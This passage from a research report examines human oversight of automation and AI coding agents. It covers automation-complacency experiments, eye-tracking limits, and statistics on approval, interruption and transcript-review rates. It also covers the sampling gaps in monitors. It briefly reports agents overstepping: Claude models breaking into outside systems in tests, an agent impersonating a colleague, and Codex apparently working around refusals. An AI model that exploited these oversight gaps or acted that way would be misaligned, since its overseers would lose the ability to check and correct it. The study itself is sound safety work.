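Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a task in which they could list exactly what an operator needed to see. Their program, AutoCAMS, simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, which the operator can accept or check against the system's readings. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, then stays visible for ten seconds.

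For most faults, the operator must open between two and four particular readings to confirm the diagnosis. The share of these required readings that the operator opens measures how thoroughly they checked. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening all of them risks missing an error, so the measure detects too little checking even when the aid is right.

In the 2008 experiment, some of the 24 participants encountered failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that failures could happen. Those who had encountered failures checked more of the readings afterwards, but still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it, generally those who had checked little. In a related experiment that year by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

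Manzey and colleagues extended this work with 56 engineering students in four groups. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. A second had an aid that named the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the steps for dealing with it. The fourth group's aid carried out those steps once the operator confirmed, and is the closest older counterpart to an AI agent with approval prompts. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis.

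The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people who worked by hand identified the fault correctly. The number of people misled did not differ significantly among the three kinds of aid.

Participants opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this figure held steady throughout the experiment. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, because the participants had learned which readings they needed. An analyst who counted all the readings together would have seen a decline and might have called it complacency.

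Participants also checked less when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a fault required two, and 93.1% when it required three or four. For the hardest faults, which also required the operator to try something on the system and watch the effect, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The people whose aid did the repairs skipped more steps on these faults than the others did, and most of the steps they skipped were trials on the system. They took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 for the other two groups with aids, although all three groups received the same diagnoses.

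In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people using the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking than those who had to do the repairs themselves. This aid acted by itself after a fixed delay unless the operator vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues note that these operators could not speed anything up by confirming early. The operators might as well have used the delay to check, whereas people with an approval button can speed things up by answering quickly.

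In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how seeing the aid fail affects people. All 88 participants used the aid that acted once the user confirmed. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, and for the other half, every diagnosis was correct until the final one. In each half, some people received five correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one, and others received twenty.

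The early failure had a lasting effect. Among the people who received twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Of the 44 people with an early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.5%). Errors fell by much more than the difference in checking would suggest, so the early failure may also have changed how carefully people read what they opened.

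A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept a wrong one. Among people who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. The difference was not significant, but it does not support the idea that people become steadily more careless as a good record grows. However, the longest session lasted two hours, and real operators work with the same system for months or years.

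### Looking without noticing

AutoCAMS logs every click, so Manzey and colleagues could find out what the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at.

| | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Left out a necessary reading | Opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who made the error had opened everything they needed to avoid it. All 16 would get a perfect score for inspection depth if it were measured from click logs.

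In the first experiment, people who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit. People who missed it spent the same time as usual. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was still right, so their earlier pace did not predict who would miss the error.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had decided and asked what they had seen. Of the five who had opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. The fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and could give no clear reason for following it.

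Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Forgetting is another possible explanation, but only 4 of the 77 people who caught the error had similar memory gaps. This suggests inattention rather than forgetting but doesn't prove it, because people who notice a contradiction have more reason to remember the figures, and the evidence comes from only five people.

Other research supports the idea that people can look straight at something and not register it. Simons and Chabris had people follow one part of the action in a video, and almost half of them failed to notice an unexpected event, such as someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges of an automated task on the display that participants were using for a manual task. People still missed the automation's failures, even though the gauges were in plain view.

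*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes an experiment with 20 pilots in a simulated Boeing 747-400. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens set the autopilot to a mode in which it would not begin the descent at the planned point. Only four pilots made sure in time that the correct mode was on. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the indicator that displayed the wrong mode and did nothing. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

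These nine pilots may not have taken in what the indicator displayed, or they may have read it correctly without understanding what the mode would do. Eye-tracking data cannot show which happened. A more noticeable indicator might help with the first problem, but the second requires training.

Mumaw and Billman list other reasons why gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio message. Pilots also notice changes in their peripheral vision. Not looking at something is therefore fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that someone was unaware of it, but looking at it is much weaker evidence that they were aware of it.

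The length of a look is ambiguous too. Mumaw and Billman cite research suggesting that skilled pilots need less time to read an instrument, so a short look can come from an expert or from someone who isn't paying attention. In the AutoCAMS experiment, people differed in whether they slowed down from their own usual pace when the readings did not fit.

Researchers usually summarise gaze as the percentage of time someone spends looking at each area, which leaves out how their eyes move between areas. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) measured how random these movements were while people did several tasks at once with the support of automation. The movements became less random when one task, keeping a target centred, needed more continuous attention. Measuring these movements gives more information about how people divide their attention,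 but it is still a record of where their eyes went.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with evidence of what people understood and did. An evaluator can ask pilots to say aloud what they notice, or briefly hide the display and ask for a value that was on it. Asking questions after the flight interferes less with the work, but the answers also depend on memory. They suggest that the best evidence may be a correct action in a situation designed to require one, since a pilot who corrects a wrong mode has very probably seen and understood it.

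### Trust and how often people look

Several studies have found that people who trust automation more watch it less. Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated process plant that they could control themselves or leave to automation. The more they trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 35 people in a driving simulator who did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust monitored the car less often, and those whose trust grew during the session also tended to monitor it less as the session went on.

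It is unclear whether trust leads people to check less or results from checking less. People who check less see fewer faults, which may lead them to trust more.

Later evidence on how trust relates to monitoring is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who trusted automation more were worse at monitoring it. But Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) gave people automation that became gradually more or less reliable, and found that how closely someone's trust followed its reliability had little to do with how many failures they caught. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed nearly perfect throughout.

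Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement, since trust may matter most for checks that nobody requires. The drivers in the simulator decided for themselves when to look up from their other task, so their trust could easily affect how often they did. The people using AutoCAMS had instructions to verify every diagnosis, and each diagnosis gave them an occasion to do it.

Some researchers have looked for the cause in personality. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment in which 40 students first filled in a questionnaire on their potential for complacency. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring an automated system. But they were also worse at a manual tracking task, and their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with those on a questionnaire about everyday mental slips. The high scorers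 may therefore have been less attentive in general, rather than too reliant on machines.

### From dials to text and code

Supervisors of AI agents usually have other work to do while the agent runs. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed most failures when they had other tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Competing work should therefore have the same effect on people who supervise agents.

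People supervising AI agents will probably also be tempted to skip laborious checks. The students whose aid did the repairs for them opened the readings but skipped the tests on the system, which took more effort. Someone supervising a coding agent could similarly read a change and approve it without running the program.

Supervisors may also rely on software to show them where to look. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people in a simulation of air traffic control who had an automated aid and also saw highlighting on aircraft that might be in conflict. When the highlighting failed along with the aid, people detected fewer of the aid's failures, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A tool that highlights the risky lines in an agent's code could similarly help a supervisor, but it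 could also draw their attention away from an error it missed.

Supervisors may look without noticing more often with AI agents than with older automation, because an agent's text gives them more expectations. The aid in AutoCAMS only named a fault, yet three people wrongly remembered the reading that fault would have produced. An AI agent often describes at length what it has done, and a supervisor who reads the description before the code may see in the code what was described, even if it isn't there.

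Other findings are harder to apply to AI agents, because reading a dial is much simpler than judging code. The students who used AutoCAMS had passed a test on its faults, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so they could tell it was wrong if they paid attention. A supervisor can read every line of a program attentively and still not know whether it is correct. That supervisor is more like those of the Boeing 747 pilots who may have read the indicator correctly without knowing what the mode would do.

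Inspection depth is also harder to measure with agents, because there is no clear total of what a supervisor needs to check. In AutoCAMS, a click revealed one reading from a short list of necessary ones. A supervisor who opens a 400-line file may need only three of those lines, or may need a different file that the agent should have changed but did not. An analyst also cannot tell from a log entry for an opened file which lines the supervisor read. Time is harder to interpret too, since a long pause may mean that the code is difficult rather than that the supervisor has noticed something wrong.

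Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker for errors that persist. A fault on a gauge may vanish before the next look, but a faulty line of code stays in the file until someone changes it. A supervisor who reviews the finished work and misses that line cannot attribute the miss to the timing of their checks. The best strategy might still leave some files unread, and the objection applies fully to someone who watches an agent live and has to stop a deletion or a payment before it goes through.

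The vigilance decrement is probably a poor guide to most work with agents. Mackworth's observers stared at a pointer for two hours and could not pause or go back, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work can do both. Other tasks and the agent itself also tend to interrupt the reviewer. In this respect reviewers are more like the airline pilots Casner and Schooler observed, who missed things after interruptions rather than because the watch had been long.

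Operators can learn from an automation failure only if they find out about it. In AutoCAMS, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so an operator who accepted a wrong diagnosis soon discovered the mistake. A supervisor may not discover an AI agent's error until weeks later, if ever. Until then, the work they approved looks like another success and gives them another reason to check less.

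## How much of AI agents' work people inspect

Most published figures on how much of AI agents' work people inspect measure only the opportunity to inspect, meaning that a person was involved in the work or the software would have shown them a prompt. An inspection happens only if the person then looks at the evidence. Opportunities can far outnumber inspections. In an Anthropic study, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that they could have read.

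Anthropic has published figures for the agents its customers build and for Claude Code. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, collected figures on the agents that AI companies use for their own research.

| What the figure counts | Share | Denominator | Date | Source | Opportunity or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
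| Tool calls with some human involvement | 73% overall; 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on the most complex | Tool calls by customers' agents | February 2026 | Anthropic | Opportunity |
| Users who have bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% | Claude Code users | June 2026 | Anthropic | Opportunity given up |
| Sessions that start with all prompts bypassed | 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Mid-2026 | Anthropic | Opportunity given up |
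| Flagged transcripts that people read | About 0.05% | About 100,000 flagged per week on Anthropic's main internal platform | 2026 | Pistillo and colleagues | Inspection |
| Agent runs passed to people for review | 0.001–0.01% | Runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents | March 2026 | Pistillo and colleagues | Opportunity |

### Human involvement in customers' agents

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. It then used its model Claude to classify whether a person was involved in each call, based on the surrounding instructions and conversation. Staff validated the method and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Text written by a person could mislead it, for instance when an agent was moderating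 a user's message and nobody was steering the agent.

Anthropic therefore calls the shares upper bounds, but they are upper bounds only on the involvement visible around a tool call. Anthropic also notes that customers may review an agent's work later, where it cannot observe them, and counting those reviews would raise the shares. The 73% figure could be too low as an estimate of how many tool calls a person eventually inspects because it leaves out these later reviews. It could also be too high, partly because a person can be involved in a task without looking at a particular action.

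The share of calls with no apparent human involvement rises from 13% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 33% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more independence. It cannot test the second explanation on its API because it cannot see how experienced the users are.

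A task can be complex without being dangerous. Claude judged only 0.8% of the million sampled calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of those 8,000 that a person checked would be a better measure of safety than the share of all calls checked, because most calls could do little harm.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build and run agents. They found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people, as Anthropic notes, and that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. This figure also measures how often people have the chance to inspect an agent's work. An agent limited to ten steps has to pause, but a person who looks only at the last step before letting it continue inspects one step in ten.

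### Permissions that waive the prompt

Claude Code users can write allow-rules that let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking, which removes the chance to inspect those commands first. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, the program the agent uses to run commands on their computer. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

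Some of these rules allow much more than they seem to. A rule that allows only Python programs, for example, also lets the agent delete files or send them elsewhere, because a Python program can do both. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. It reports that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has waived nearly all control over commands. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, the two groups together make up about 24% of active users.

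The 62% in the table includes anyone who has ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a person who starts many sessions counts many times. Neither figure is the share of actions that ran without a prompt. For example, if sessions that start with prompts bypassed averaged 100 actions and all others averaged 20, that 25% of sessions would contain 62.5% of all actions.

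A developer who bypasses every permission prompt may still read all the changed code before accepting it, and it is possible to answer every prompt without reading any of the code. Experienced users auto-approve more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so at least some of them are watching it work.

Since automated checking became the default in August 2026, many users no longer have to opt out of prompts themselves. People who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations could at first choose whether to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

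Automated checking reduces the number of actions people are asked to review, but it can increase the number that get any check at all. While it is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules, so commands that previously ran unchecked now go through the classifier. A person may never see a blocked action, because Claude usually looks for a safer alternative by itself. At the software company Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions after mid-May, but this figure doesn't measure how often people inspected the work.

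People then tend to shift their checking to the finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run research overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning. A pull request is a set of code changes proposed for the main program. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted automated checking, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. If total review time stays the same, each pull request gets about 20% less of it on average. Automated checking may not have caused the increase, since the people who use it may have been more productive anyway.

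### Human review inside AI companies

AI companies' own agents produce far more text than people could read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

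At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did and wrote) a week as potentially harmful. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

Pistillo and colleagues combined two Anthropic reports to estimate the share of all transcripts that people read. The figure of 50 transcripts read a week comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to its report on measuring the pace of AI development, one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. If 100,000 weekly flags are 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read one in every one to two million. Anthropic has not published the total, and the calculation covers only its most-used internal platform. The estimate would also be inaccurate if the reports counted transcripts in different ways or at different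 times.

The OpenAI figure is also an inference, which Pistillo and colleagues drew from OpenAI's March 2026 report on how it monitors its internal coding agents. It is the share of runs that the monitoring passed to people, who may not have read them carefully.

Both companies' figures cover only dedicated safety review. If an employee asks an agent for a program and then reads the code, that check is not counted in the 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. The evidence supports this for safety review, but not for all human checking.

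It is harder to establish how much employees check in their ordinary work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, but that figure does not measure how much of the code people read before it was merged. Time does limit how much people can check. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents' work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday.

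### Random samples and flagged samples

Reading one transcript in a million may be negligible or useful, depending on how people choose that transcript. A random sample gives every transcript the same chance of selection, so a reader can use it to estimate how common an error is. But small random samples rarely contain rare events. If an event occurs in one transcript in 10,000, the chance that 50 random transcripts include at least one is

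1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.5%

Finding no problems in 50 transcripts is also weak evidence of safety. If a problem occurs in a fraction p of transcripts, the chance of finding none in 50 is (1 − p)^50, so a reader who finds none can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 transcripts and find none, which would take more than eleven years at 50 a week.

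These figures hold only if the reader recognises the event whenever it appears. If the reader would miss half of the cases, finding none in 50 transcripts means only that the true rate is below about 12%.

Reading flagged transcripts is a much better way to find rare problems than reading transcripts at random. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, and a filter flags 1,000, including 80 of the harmful ones. A person who reads 50 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, will find four harmful ones on average and has more than a 98% chance of finding at least one. If they read 50 chosen at random from the whole million, the chance would be only 0.5%.

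However, the filter missed 20 harmful transcripts, and people can't find that number by reading only the flagged ones. They also have to sample the unflagged ones. Only about one in 50,000 of those is harmful in this example, so a small sample will almost certainly contain no harmful transcripts. If someone read 50 unflagged transcripts and found them all harmless, they could rule out only that the filter had missed more than about 58,000 harmful ones.

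The share of harmful cases among flagged work is also a poor guide to the share among all work. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checking. These percentages don't apply to all sessions, and they may not show which type of session is safer. If the system flagged more harmless sessions among those with automated checking, their percentage would be lower even if they were no safer.

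A filter can also miss incidents because the search leaves out some transcripts. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude's review of these found the same four incidents.

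If each incident took up a single transcript, a random sample of 50 transcripts from that collection would have had about a 1 in 2.4 million chance of including any of them. The search was practical only with a filter, and the one used looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find misconduct that left no such signs.

Supervisors who inspect a run only when an agent or a tool reports a problem can also miss most failures. An agent, a tool or another checker flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

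### How developers choose what to inspect

Individual developers tend to choose what to read based on what is at stake and what they can check quickly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers explained how they chose what to read, but nobody counted how much code they opened.

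The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

Such signs may come too late to prevent damage. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A supervisor alerted by the long wait would have found the problem only after the agent had renamed the account.

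Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could do without live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks. These finished quickly, and the results were fairly easy to check. Skipping live monitoring would be riskier with an agent that works unattended overnight.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and how thoroughly they checked depended on how they would use the code. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. This resembles Carbonell's rule that pilots should give an instrument more attention if missing a problem on it would have worse consequences.

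To save time, many developers also substituted something easier to read for the code:

- **The plan.** Some developers agreed a detailed plan with the agent and later judged the work largely by that plan. Reading a plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code, but the agent may not follow it. One developer said that agents sometimes went off on a tangent despite their instructions.
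- **Test results.** Developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. The inspection would then move to the tests, which the developer in the invented session skipped.
- **Summaries and outlines.** One developer looked over the names and inputs of the functions in the code and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. A diagram can expose a missing part, but an agent that has misunderstood its own code may draw the same misunderstanding.

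Developers trusted agents more on subjects the developers knew less about. One relied on the model's use of a programming library because they had never used it themselves. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers matched. This comparison helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

A third developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but a beginner is poorly qualified to judge the code.

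Corrections add to the work of reviewing. When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, it may also change other parts of the code, so several developers felt they had to review everything again. For a 400-line program, rereading all the code after each of two rounds of corrections would bring the total to 1,200 lines. A developer who checks only the requested corrections after the first review may accept other changes without seeing them.

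## Refusals, interruptions and takeovers: what intervention rates mean

A supervisor who sees a problem in an agent's work can step in at several points. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

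If the agent had presented a plan first, the user could have edited it to leave the server alone. They could have refused the deletion when the agent asked for permission. Once the command was running, they could have interrupted it and saved whatever branches remained. They could also have taken over by stopping the agent and deleting the right branches themselves.

Adding these interventions together hides large differences between them. An edit to a plan can prevent dozens of bad actions, whereas a refusal prevents one. An interruption usually comes after the agent has already done something. A user may take over when there is no error, because doing the last step by hand is quicker. A rate that counts only refusals and interruptions also leaves out the limits developers set in advance and the planning they do jointly with the agent, both of which Dhanorkar and colleagues count as oversight.

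A refusal doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of 18 software practitioners described refusing several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the new route is safe. But a supervisor who refuses three versions of the same deletion adds three refusals to the log for one objection. The log can also contain a refusal for a deletion that went ahead, because the supervisor refused the first version and overlooked the second.

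### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%, but the reason is unclear from these figures. The agent may have asked for fewer things that users disliked, or users may have read the prompts less carefully. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because many users had waived the prompts for some commands.

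The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than prompts, and suspects that many approve prompts by reflex. But a plan covers many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual actions, and each objection is independent of the others. The chance that a plan of 16 actions contains at least one they object to is

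1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

Someone who read every prompt and every plan equally carefully could therefore produce both figures. People may also reject a plan with nothing wrong or dangerous in it because they prefer a different design. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people caught fewer of them later in a session, which is better evidence of reflexive approval.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy found that new Claude Code users let the agent run on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The trade publication The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the experienced end of that range at roughly 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

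Anthropic explains both trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in only when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two rates don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. The default settings at the time required manual approval, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took time to change the settings.

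The rate per turn may also overstate how much more often experienced users interrupt. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in, but experienced users may assign longer tasks. If new users' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 20, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action (0.45% versus 0.5%).

People interrupt for many reasons besides catching an error. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a summary of the Anthropic study, reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context and 17% happened because the agent seemed slow or stuck. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. An interruption that supplies context might prevent a serious mistake or only save the agent a few minutes of searching.

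The agent's own behaviour also affects the rate. Anthropic found that on very complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask the user a question over twice as often as the user interrupts it. A well-timed question can make an interruption unnecessary, so a supervisor may interrupt less when an agent asks more questions, without being less attentive.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Suppose that every intervention corrected one error and that the agent made ten errors per session in August, so staff caught 54% of them. By December, the agent could have been making only about six errors per session, with staff still catching 54%, or it could still have been making ten, with staff catching only 33%.

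Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. This makes fewer errors the more likely explanation for the drop in interventions, although the average number of interventions also covers easier tasks. Staff may also have become less watchful, and a large enough improvement in the agent could hide a drop in the share of errors they caught.

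### Two supervisors with the same approval rate

Suppose that two supervisors each answer the same 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, and each refuses 30.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Harmful actions refused | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sound actions refused | 21 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |
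| Sensitivity (d') | 3.31 | 0.61 |

Suppose two supervisors, A and B, each review 1,000 prompts, 10 of which ask to approve a harmful action. Both approve 97% of the prompts, the same share as Claude Code's users, but A catches nine of the harmful actions and B catches only one. B does barely better than someone who refuses 30 prompts at random, who would catch 0.3 harmful actions on average.

The reason is that the refusal rate combines three quantities. If b is the base rate of harmful actions, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

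refusal rate = b × D + (1 − b) × F

If people refuse 3% of actions and 1% of actions are harmful, the share of harmful actions they refuse (D) could be anything from 0 to 100%. Over that whole range, the share of sound actions they refuse (F) would fall only from about 3.0% to 2.0%. When harmful actions are rare, the refusal rate depends mostly on how people treat sound actions.

Re-examining the 30 refused prompts would quickly show that 9 of A's refusals were justified and only 1 of B's was. Finding the harmful prompts each supervisor approved would take much longer. A random sample of 100 approved prompts would contain, on average, about 0.9 harmful ones for B and 0.1 for A, so it would often contain none for either supervisor.

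*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how approval rates can mislead. In its experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

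One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The approval rates, calculated from Yan's counts, were about 73% for the first group and 59% for the second. The second group refused more often because seven of its ten prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for the first group. It still blocked slightly less of the overreach, 54% compared with 60%.

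Before the day began, a third group wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask or must never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The group blocked only 40% of the overreach. Of the 97 actions they blocked, 31 fell under a "never" rule and produced no prompt, so a count of refusals would leave out almost a third of the actions they blocked.

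People with rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% for people who saw every action and 46% for those who saw the model's selection. The cause isn't clear. People who strongly opposed an action may have chosen "never", so that only more willing people saw prompts for it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, because that total includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

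An approved overreach is also not always a missed error. Of the people who saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but which many of them may have welcomed. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A detection rate depends on which actions count as errors, and Yan judged that by the assigned task rather than by what each participant wanted.

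A high acceptance rate may not mean that a person accepted the work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a page of pull request statistics, lists merge rates for seven agents, from 43.3% for Google's Jules to 91.5% for Claude Code. It warns that an agent with a high merge rate and a low review rate is merging its own work.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Approval rates can be more informative when they track the same people as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who reviewed pull requests that coding agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each person had reviewed at least ten such pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

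| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | Each reviewer's first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the code | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | Each reviewer's first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

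About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same. The increase was clearest for GitHub's own agent, Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor could have arisen by chance, because they were small or there were few reviewers.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects to check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human-written code, in 30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%, but by June they approved it about 10 percentage points more often. Approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, so a general increase in leniency can't explain the trend. However, these are monthly averages, and only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough of agents' code in both periods to measure how the same person's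 approval rate changed.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they became habituated and inspected less. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload.

The evidence that workload affects approval is weak. Reviewers took longer to respond, which suggests a growing queue, but those who took longer were not reliably more likely to approve. Response times include any hours a pull request waited unread, so longer times don't show that people read more slowly or more carefully.

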